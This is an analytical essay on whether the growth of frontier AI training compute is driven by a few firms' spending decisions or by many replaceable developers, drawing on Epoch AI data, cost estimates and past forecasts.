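# Whether the growth of frontier AI training compute reflects many actors or a few firms' decisions

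## What training compute is and how its growth is measured

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, nearly all of them multiplications and additions, used to train an AI model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on a large body of data. The training compute of the largest models has grown by a factor of four to five every year for more than a decade, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centres. At that rate, the largest training runs become between one thousand and three thousand times larger in five years.

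The growth of training compute is usually compared to Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and the industry stayed near that pace for decades. People compare the two trends because both look like straight lines on a logarithmic graph, and because Moore's law has a familiar explanation. So many chipmakers, equipment suppliers and laboratories contributed that no single failure visibly affected the overall trend. Training compute doubles every five or six months, and only a small number of companies train the largest models, so it is much less obvious that the same explanation applies.

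### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second, while training compute is a total. If the developer has disclosed its hardware, the estimate is a product of four terms:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

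Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Typical values for large runs are 30 to 50 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's guide to its own methods. The guide works through ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 250 of Nvidia's V100 chips running for ten days. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With utilisation at 0.3, the sum is

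2,500 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Two of these inputs, the 16-bit format and the utilisation, are assumptions.

When a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly. For each token, which is a word or a fragment of one, each connection in the network requires about two operations on the forward pass and about four on the backward pass, which calculates the corrections. Training a language model on its data once therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Epoch AI's table of models lists Llama 3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which by this rule corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

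Some developers publish no details of their hardware or data. In these cases, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method is much less reliable. When Epoch tested it on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

The database therefore gives error bands of a factor of 3 in either direction for entries labeled "confident", 10 for "likely" and about 30 for "speculative". The guide uses GPT-4, one of the most important points on the graph, as its example of a speculative estimate because the figure is based on second-hand reports of OpenAI's hardware and training time.

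These bands matter little for the long-term trend, because the graph spans twelve orders of magnitude and a threefold error in one model hardly moves a line through hundreds of them. They matter much more when comparing firms. The table that holds the Llama figure lists xAI's Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from the same month, at 2.1 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3 and 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. Grok 3's training compute was therefore about 1.7 times GPT-4.5's according to the table, but about seven times according to the list.

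### One run and a firm's whole stock of chips

A model's training compute covers only the final training run, which produced the model, and the training of any earlier base model it builds on. It excludes the small-scale experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models that the developer pays for before that run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. Final runs' share of actual operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

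A firm's compute stock is larger still. It includes all the AI chips the firm operates for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, up from about 103,000 two years earlier. Research and inference each used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

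Frontier developers, the companies that train the models, do not own most of those chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from cloud companies. The largest of these (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle) are called hyperscalers, as is Meta, which builds on the same scale for its own use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips. The frontier developer is therefore often a different company from the one whose capital expenditure, or capex, pays for the data centre, so anyone counting decisions has to choose which of the two to count.

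Epoch AI estimates that xAI (now SpaceXAI) used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4 in 2025. By a rough calculation, OpenAI's stock of chips at the end of that year could supply that much compute in under six days. No developer gives its whole stock to one run, and there are technical limits on how many chips can usefully work on one model. Still, a firm can make its next run much larger or smaller without buying more chips, so the size of the largest runs reflects how firms allocate their chips as well as how much they spend.

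### The competing growth rates

Published growth rates differ because they are fitted to different sets of models. "Notable" models are those that advanced the state of the art, gathered more than a thousand citations, found wide use or had historical importance. "Frontier" models, as Epoch AI uses the term, were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. For language models, Epoch AI counts only the top five. Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's May 2024 analysis. The second row is a later fit to 428 models, and the last row is Epoch AI's current figure for language models.

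| Set of models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable models, later data | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2× |
| Running top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Running top ten, after the slowdown | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
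| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

(The text that accompanies the later fit gives 4.4 where its results give 4.7. Both lie inside the interval.)

Every growth rate cited here comes from fitting a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute, plotted against its release date. If the line rises by *b* a year, compute grows by a factor of 10^*b* a year. For frontier language models *b* is 0.7, so compute grows fivefold a year and doubles every 5.2 months. The intervals in the 2024 analysis come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample of models from the dataset, with repeats allowed, fitting the line to each sample and keeping the middle 90 per cent of the slopes.

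This kind of interval reflects the uncertainty from which models happen to be in the dataset. It does not account for systematic error in the compute estimates, and it assumes that the models are independent of one another. If a few firms set the size of many of these models, or copy one another, the dataset contains less independent information than the number of models suggests, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

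The trend also fits the later set of notable models loosely, with time accounting for only 60 per cent of the variation. From the summer of 2025 alone, that set includes both Grok 4 and a Google DeepMind weather model about fifty thousand times smaller. The top ten models vary much less, and their growth rate hardly changes if the cut-off is moved. For every cut-off from five to twenty, the slope over the whole period is between 5.15 and 5.44.

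The top-ten growth rate depends on the period measured. Epoch AI found that two lines with a bend around 2018 fit the frontier better than one line did, and this held in every bootstrap sample. Growth after the bend was 4.2 times a year, or 3.3 if one includes two AlphaGo systems that Epoch set aside as outliers. The bend could fall anywhere from late 2016 to August 2019. Epoch tentatively suggests that researchers in the early 2010s ran experiments that were small for the hardware already available, so they could scale up quickly by using more of it, while runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. If so, the slowdown had little to do with any one company's plans. Over five years, growth of 5.3 times a year leads to runs about three times as large as growth of 4.2 times a year does.

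Training compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year mostly because early language models used much less compute than the largest AI models in the field. They caught up by about mid-2020, and compute for the ten largest language models then grew about fivefold a year.

GPT-3, released in May 2020, was trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of four times a year from that point would predict 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. These figures are close to Epoch's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. But the fourfold rate benefits from hindsight. The data available in June 2020 gave growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the top ten, and forecasts based on these rates would have differed by a factor of about 15 by the end of 2023.

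Growth estimates over short windows are even less precise. For notable models between February 2022 and May 2024, the central estimate was that training compute grew 4.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. That interval is so wide that a firm, or even the whole industry, could have changed course for two years without a detectable change in the fitted growth rate.

### Where the data stop

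Grok 4, from July 2025, was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of September 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This figure is uncertain. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the estimated 246 million H100-hours would yield 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP only at 57 per cent utilisation, which is above the usual range. xAI may have run its chips unusually well or used a faster number format, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. Both estimates rely largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

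Little is known about the training compute of other models from around the time of Grok 4. For OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI says only that training probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. These reasoning models use extra computation while answering, which makes their benchmark scores an unreliable basis for estimating training compute. No public estimate exists for the closed models of 2026, and none of the ten newest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, up to 18 November 2026, gives a training-compute figure for a model of that year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, still gives a fivefold annual growth rate for frontier language models. If training compute kept growing four to five times a year after Grok 4, a record run in November 2026 would use roughly 3 to 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but outsiders have no good way to check whether one took place.

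The gaps are also systematic. The developers that publish least are among those with the most chips, so the "largest known run" depends partly on which developers disclose information about their runs.

### A maximum, a small sample and a sum

"Driven by a few firms" can mean different things depending on which quantity one has in mind.

The record run is the largest training run at a given date. Because it is a maximum, one developer sets it, and it moves in steps. In the 2025 table, Gemini Ultra held the record for fourteen months, until Grok 3 raised it sevenfold in a day. A firm far below the record can double its efforts or close down without changing the record.

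The running top ten is a small sample. In September 2025, where the same table ends, six companies accounted for the ten largest models. No single model determines the slope, but a firm with two or three entries can influence it substantially. A developer that stops scaling up also soon drops out of the top ten, so its later models no longer enter the fit. Frontier growth may look regular partly because the fit excludes developers that fell behind.

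The world's compute stock is a sum across firms, so each firm counts in proportion to the compute it holds. The closest regular measure is the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which tracks additions to the stock. Epoch AI finds that this quarterly figure has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The rate since 2024 is half that of training compute for frontier language models. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while because most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, and a few developers can take a larger share of the total or train for longer.

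The same decision by one firm can greatly change one measure of compute growth and barely affect another. In an invented example, ten developers each train one model a year. The leader's run is three times the size of each of the others, and all ten normally grow fourfold a year. If the leader repeats its old run one year while the other nine grow as usual, the record for the largest run rises by a third instead of fourfold. Total compute across the ten runs grows 3.25-fold, and the average on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly what a fitted line follows, grows about 3.5-fold. If one of the nine followers repeats its old run instead, the record still grows fourfold, the total grows 3.75-fold, and the logarithmic average again grows about 3.5-fold.

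The question is how many decisions would have to change for the trend to change. The trend is the growth of training compute at the frontier, measured in either the top ten models or the narrower set of language models. It changes if growth stays outside the range of about four to six times a year for long enough to show in a fit, which on the evidence above takes more than two years. A decision is a company's choice of how much compute to buy, rent or commit to its largest training runs.

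The growth trend reflects the decisions of one or two firms if it could be changed by a firm-specific shock, one that alters a single company's compute growth but not its rivals'. If the trend would change only after many firms had independently changed their minds, training compute resembles the familiar picture of Moore's law. But counting firms can mislead, because companies that respond to the same chip prices, investors and research results may all change course after a common shock, an event that affects most of them at once, even though none of them could have changed the trend alone.

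## The view that a few firms' spending decisions set the trend

On this view, training compute has grown so fast because a handful of companies kept deciding to spend more on it. The view is a reconstruction. The people whose arguments support it were mostly asking how long the growth could last, or why one laboratory had built a model that richer ones had not. Put together, their arguments make three claims:

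1. Training compute has grown mainly because developers spend more on each run, and only secondarily because a dollar buys more computation.
2. A few boards, chief executives and founders decide how much to spend.
3. They could decide otherwise.

The claim about spending can be tested with cost estimates and with breakdowns of the growth into more chips, longer training and faster chips. The claim about who decides can be tested by looking at how concentrated chips and capital are. The claim that those people could decide otherwise is the hardest to test. The relevant evidence is what happens to the frontier when one developer holds back, and how much choice investors, governments and chip suppliers leave a firm.

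### OpenAI's measurement and Carey's reply

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute used to train fifteen well-known AI systems. The earliest was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was trained on two graphics cards in under a week. The latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs from Google's DeepMind laboratory. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months and grew 300,000-fold, compared with the sevenfold increase that Moore's law would have given.

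Better chips explained part of the difference. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were "willing to pay the economic cost". Between 2014 and 2016, by OpenAI's account, splitting the training data across more chips brought diminishing returns, so a company could not get a much more useful training run just by spending more. New methods after 2016 raised that limit.

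OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959 and found that before 2012 training compute had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. The booms and busts in AI funding over those decades had little visible effect on that rate. If training runs grew only as fast as chips improved, the budget for a typical large run can't have changed much. After 2012, budgets began to grow too.

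Two months after OpenAI's post, Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) converted the growth in compute into growth in cost. Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, started from a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure in OpenAI's original text according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. At that pace the largest run grows tenfold in 0.97 years, or by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, or by 0.08 to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. Subtracting this leaves cost growth of 0.78 to 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, so the largest run became ten times more expensive every 1.05 to 1.3 years. (Carey gives 1.1 to 1.4 because his footnotes use 0.97, the number of years, as the yearly rate.) By this reckoning, higher spending accounted for between three-quarters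 and nine-tenths of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Carey then estimated how long developers could afford to continue the trend. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, at about $10 million. Amazon and Google each had a research budget of around $20 billion a year, 2,000 times as much, which he took as the most a private company could spend on one experiment. Spending would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years if the trend continued. A US government willing to spend 1 per cent of GDP could sustain the trend for five or six years. Carey called these figures upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had recently told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to last another five years, which Carey thought bold.

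A March 2019 forum post, *On AI and Compute*, repeated Carey's reasoning and estimated that the trend could continue for at most about two and a half more years. The post said firms would probably be reluctant to take money from other research. One commenter disagreed, arguing that manufacturers would build more chip factories if a new use for processors were profitable enough.

The 3.4-month doubling trend had already broken. Training AlphaGo Zero in 2017 took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), and training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took 3,640. The record for training compute had doubled once in 31 months, when the trend implied nine doublings. A later post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, also found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's trend implied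 about ten.

The stall in record training compute is some of the better evidence that firms had a choice. It came when the largest runs cost less than a thousandth of what Carey thought a single company could afford, so lack of money did not stop firms from going further. They may have seen no good use for a bigger run, or no way to carry one out. The stall also partly reflects how the trend is measured, since AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other models of its time, and the compute of the running top ten kept growing about fourfold a year.

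### GPT-3 as one laboratory's bet

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a forum post from the summer of 2020, estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. The post argued that any of them could spend $1 billion on a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 if its executives wanted to.

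Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) most directly states the view that individual decisions matter. Gwern, an independent writer, argued that the limiting factor in scaling was "less hardware than human". Google Brain and DeepMind, then separate laboratories under the same parent company, had the chips, budgets and staff. In his account, they did not believe, as OpenAI's leading researchers did, that a simple network would keep gaining abilities as it grew. Google Brain wanted results it could use in products such as Google Translate. DeepMind expected to assemble general intelligence piece by piece from algorithms it still had to invent, and it scaled up a system only once it had a design that solved a hard problem.

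Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI had no parent company with Google's income. It could not beat DeepMind with the same methods, so it had little to lose by gambling on scale. Gwern called this a "startup-like bet" and wrote that OpenAI's competitors lacked "the courage of their convictions".

He had only indirect evidence of what other laboratories believed, drawn from their publications, interviews and researchers' comments on Twitter. As a test, he proposed watching whether organisations outside the usual few started training models on this scale. On 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, he reported that no other model came near it. None had even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, a tenth of GPT-3's size.

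The gap after GPT-3 lasted about a year and a half. Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG followed in October 2021 and DeepMind's Gopher in December, both with more parameters than GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern listed large models from Google Brain, DeepMind and Facebook, and complained that people now found scaling too obvious to be interesting.

OpenAI's bet on GPT-3 is much stronger evidence that one firm can change when training compute reaches a given level than that it can change how fast compute grows. Gopher came 19 months after GPT-3. If every later large run had happened 19 months later than it did without GPT-3, then at growth of four to five times a year, the frontier at any given date would have been roughly a tenth as high. That is a large effect for one company's decision, and the true delay might have been longer, because Google Brain and DeepMind had GPT-3's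 results to learn from. But the growth rate could have been exactly the same.

Gwern came close to this position in 2022. He thought that "the wrong person here or there" could prevent a particular model from existing, but that the field could make up the delay later as long as hardware kept improving.

Notes he added in 2025 complicate the picture further. He had predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose popularity nobody had foreseen, and the largest companies panicked. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged Google Brain with DeepMind and told the new laboratory to build a competitor, which became Gemini. His order redirected one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, so in that sense very few people made the decision. But he was reacting to a rival's success,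 as were the heads of other companies, and a different chief executive might have done the same.

Growth in the record for training compute seems to reflect individual decisions. The record doubled in the 31 months before GPT-3's release, then grew nearly seventyfold in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, both of which OpenAI trained.

### The forecast that the trend would become unaffordable

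In January 2022, Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, returned to Carey's question in *AI and Compute*. They extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend and estimated its cost using Google's public rates for renting its AI chips. One petaflop/s-day cost about $450 if the chips always ran at maximum speed. This method put the cost of training GPT-3 at $1.65 million. They thought $4.6 million was more realistic, but deliberately kept their prices low to avoid exaggerating the problem. A model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million.

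They compared the line with the largest things that governments had paid for:

| Point of comparison | Cost | Date at which a single run would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility (US fusion laboratory) | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
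| US GDP | the whole economy | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would delay the break in the trend only slightly. If the compute available per dollar doubled every four years, the projected training cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027. Chip supply implied a similar limit, since by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break "within two to three years at the latest" and pointed out that GPT-3 was already below the trend line, which stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when the model came out. They expected growth to slow rather than stop abruptly, with progress then depending more on better algorithms and on adapting existing models to particular uses.

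They were right that training compute would fall below the line. Grok 4, the largest known run, used about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. The line passed that level around September 2022 and was about a thousand times higher when Grok 4 came out in July 2025. June 2026 has passed, and no one has spent an amount equal to US GDP on a language model.

The paper's broader expectation was much less accurate. The record for training compute grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, or a little over fourfold a year. Developers found better algorithms and adapted their models to particular uses, but they also made training runs much larger. The paper had suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned its attention to products such as Codex, its programming model. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later, with roughly seventy times GPT-3's compute.

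This record of early pessimism is the main objection to the spending view. If growth depends on a few companies spending ever more, it should stop when they reach the limit of what they can pay, and people who reasoned this way expected that limit too soon. The objection has some force against using the view to predict an imminent halt, but much less against the view itself. Carey took existing research budgets as the ceiling, and Lohn and Musser used famous public projects to judge what was plausible, so both analyses treated the willingness to spend as roughly fixed. Companies then raised their budgets, as one would expect if they were free to set them.

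However, this is also what one would expect if growing revenue and eager investors left the firms little choice. The failed forecasts show that outsiders could not infer the spending limit from the firms' existing accounts, but not whether the people who raised the budgets were free to keep them unchanged. According to an August 2026 case study listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's expansion suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Forecasters who expect money to run out soon still have to explain cases like this.

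### What the largest runs have cost

The early arguments used rough prices for one or two models. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated costs for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each of which ranked in the top ten by training compute at its release. Their preferred method charges each training run for the value its chips lose during the run.

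The method first works out what a chip is worth when training begins. Chips lose value because newer ones offer more computation for the money, and the authors put this loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28 per cent in the first year. The cost of the run is then approximately

value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Suppose a developer buys a chip for $10,000 and begins training a year later. The chip is then worth about $7,200. If the run uses it for 2,000 hours, or twelve weeks, the formula charges the run about $530. The authors include servers and networking in the price of each chip and add the cost of electricity. They leave out the data-centre building and, in this version, staff and preliminary experiments.

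By this method, the cost of frontier training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, Cottier and colleagues priced the same kind of models at cloud rental rates, which made the costs about twice as high but gave nearly the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year. Leaving out the models trained on Google's own chips changes the estimate more, to a factor of about three a year. Nineteen of the 41 models ran on these chips, which Google doesn't sell, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess what the chips cost.

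These figures support the claim that growth comes mainly from spending, though less strongly than Carey's did. Costs rose 2.4 times a year while compute for the top ten grew about 4.2 times a year, so spending accounts for roughly three-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. That share rises to nearly four-fifths with Epoch AI's more recent estimates, in which training costs grow 3.5 times a year and compute for frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) also attributes most of the growth in notable models' compute since 2010 to increased spending.

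Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. A chart that Dror Poleg maintains from Epoch AI's data showed that by July 2026 the most expensive run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it almost twenty times. The chart covers only models whose cost Epoch can estimate, so the shortfall may be due more to firms keeping information secret than to their limiting spending. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, but no public estimate confirms that any did.

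The cost of hardware also limits who can make these decisions. The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 covers only the value that the chips lost during training. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. A company that wants to train such a model has to own that hardware or persuade someone else to provide it. The researchers concluded that only a handful of large companies and government institutions could afford to work at the frontier.

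But the few firms that can still afford record training runs are not free to decide on their own. OpenAI could not fund its bet on scaling with donations. As Gwern noted in 2020, it created a for-profit subsidiary to take in investment. Training costs have since grown far beyond what most developers can cover themselves. This has reduced the number of companies that can attempt a record run and given investors and cloud providers more say over whether one happens.

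## The view that the trend sums many contributors

The organisations with the largest models have changed several times since 2010, yet training compute has kept growing several-fold a year. That is hard to explain if the growth depends on the decisions of a few firms. On the view that the trend sums many developers' decisions, one developer's caution matters little because another makes up for it. Similarly, an insurer's total claims stay fairly steady even though nobody can predict which customers will have accidents.

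Few people have explicitly defended this view for training compute. The case for it comes from Epoch AI's data and the usual explanation of Moore's law, and combines two claims. The replaceability claim is that if any one firm had stayed out, another would have trained a similar model at about the same time. The averaging claim is that growth looks smooth because the surprises in many independent efforts cancel out. The evidence for replaceability is fairly good, at least for the past, but the evidence for averaging is weak.

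### From universities to companies

Epoch AI's table of notable models lists five from 2010, all from universities (two from Bonn and one each from Montreal, MIT and Johns Hopkins). The University of Toronto joined them in 2011 and trained AlexNet in 2012. Oxford was the last university to have the largest run in the table, in September 2014. Its image classifier VGG16 held that place for six days, until a Google translation model used almost five times as much compute. By September 2025, the ten largest models all came from companies.

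At least a dozen organisations, about half of them universities, have at some point had the largest training run in the table. The most recent is xAI, whose first model in the table dates from November 2023 and which took the record with Grok 3 in February 2025. If a newcomer can do this in fifteen months, established developers can't hold the frontier back just by slowing down.

But replacing a leading developer has become much more expensive. The cluster that trained Grok 3 cost an estimated $4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A university department could afford a record training run in 2010, and Google could take over from the universities using data centres it already had. The turnover of the 2010s is therefore weak evidence of how quickly someone would replace a leading developer today.

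### Projecting from GPT-3

The best quantitative support for replaceability is Epoch AI's 2024 projection from GPT-3 to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

| Growth per year from GPT-3 | March 2023 (GPT-4) | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2× (notable models, data to June 2020) | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 4× | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5× | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9× (top ten, data to June 2020) | 7 × 10²⁵ | 27 × 10²⁵ |
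| Estimated actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Epoch AI calculated the rows for 4× and 5×. The other two rows use the same arithmetic.

Both models fall between the 4× and 5× projections. However, Epoch AI chose that range with hindsight, so Grok 4, which came out the year after the projection, is a fairer test. Growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3 gives between 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025, and the estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶. Three rival companies, one of which had no models when GPT-3 came out, trained models close to the same trend line.

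The fit looks better than it is because each comparison falls on the day a new model raised the record. On the day before GPT-4's release, the largest model in Epoch AI's table was Google's Minerva, at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of what the 4× line predicted. On the day before Grok 3's release, the record was about a quarter of the prediction. A fivefold shortfall looks small on a logarithmic graph that spans twelve orders of magnitude, where it takes up only 6 per cent of the height, but at fourfold annual growth it means the frontier was fourteen months behind.

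A much longer gap appears earlier in the table, after Google's translation system GNMT set a record of 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016. Three years later the record had risen by only about a third, whereas fourfold annual growth would have raised it about sixtyfold. It then rose about 35-fold in less than nine months, ending with GPT-3. These dates depend on Epoch AI's current estimate for AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 1/250 of OpenAI's estimate. With OpenAI's figure, the stall runs from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3. In either case, the compute of the running top ten kept growing, so the frontier trend looks smooth partly because it follows ten models rather than one.

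### Growth within single companies

Epoch AI also measured the growth of training compute inside three companies, using models that ranked among each company's ten largest when they came out. The compute used for OpenAI's top models grew 5.3-fold a year between August 2017 and May 2024 (90% interval: 2.5 to 10.2). Google DeepMind's grew 4.9-fold a year from July 2012 (interval: 3.8 to 6.1), counting Google Brain and DeepMind together even before they merged. Meta's grew 7.1-fold a year from July 2015, with an interval of 4.8 to 10.1 that Epoch AI labels 90% in one place and 80% in another.

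These rates support replaceability, because three companies with different owners and research programmes scaled up at a broadly similar pace. They do not support averaging, the idea that the industry's growth is smooth because variations among independent efforts cancel out. If that were the cause, each company's growth should be more erratic than the total, and some companies should grow much faster than others. Companies that all grow about fivefold a year would produce a fivefold trend without any cancelling out. The similar rates suggest that the companies are responding to the same conditions or to one another.

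Even the similarity is uncertain, because the intervals are so wide. Over five years, growth at the bottom of OpenAI's interval multiplies compute by about 100, and growth at the top multiplies it by about 110,000. The central estimates also differ more than they seem to, since at these rates the training compute of Meta's top models would grow six times as much as that of Google DeepMind's over five years. The estimates also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI found growth of 10.9 times a year when it used only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, with an interval from 4 to 63. The three companies also trained many of the models in the frontier dataset, so the agreement between their growth and the industry's partly reflects overlapping data.

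The models that followed GPT-3 show clearer evidence of imitation. Epoch AI's table lists eight language models from August 2021 to August 2022 that each used between 3.5 and 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³. Two of them, Meta's OPT-175B and the BigScience research collaboration's BLOOM-176B, also had almost exactly GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The size of these eight models mostly reflects OpenAI's decision about GPT-3, even though they appear on a graph as eight separate contributors. They also came out more than a year after GPT-3, when a model on the trend line would have used several times as much compute.

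Developers seem to share doubts as well as ambitions. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions reports from the autumn of 2024 that companies no longer saw enough benefit from scaling up pretraining, the initial training on a large body of data. Independent developers would probably not lose confidence in scaling at the same time unless they were seeing similar results or reading the same news.

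### How many developers follow the leaders

Replaceability also depends on how many developers are close enough to take over. The number of large models has grown. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 that probably passed that threshold. The two from 2017 were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI's later table puts both far below the threshold.

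By June 2025, just over two years after GPT-4's release, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. They came from twelve developers, including the oil company Saudi Aramco and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic developed 19 of the 33.

Epoch AI also projected how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. It simulated each year's releases, assuming that the compute of the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year and that other models would be spread out below it much as they had been since 2010, with some adjustment for how many were near the top. The median projection was 10 models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Other assumptions gave from 61 to 528 by 2030. In a test using data up to 2022, the method's forecasts for 2024 missed by five models on average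 at each compute threshold. Public data are too thin to check the newer forecast properly, since the table that ends in September 2025 lists only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

A rising number of models above a fixed compute threshold doesn't show that many developers could keep the trend going. As the largest training run grows, the threshold falls further behind it. By July 2025, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP used only a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. In Epoch AI's lowest scenario, just one or two developers keep investing at the frontier, yet the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP still reaches 61. The projection also takes the growth of the largest run as an input, so it can't be used to test whether that growth would continue if the leaders stopped.

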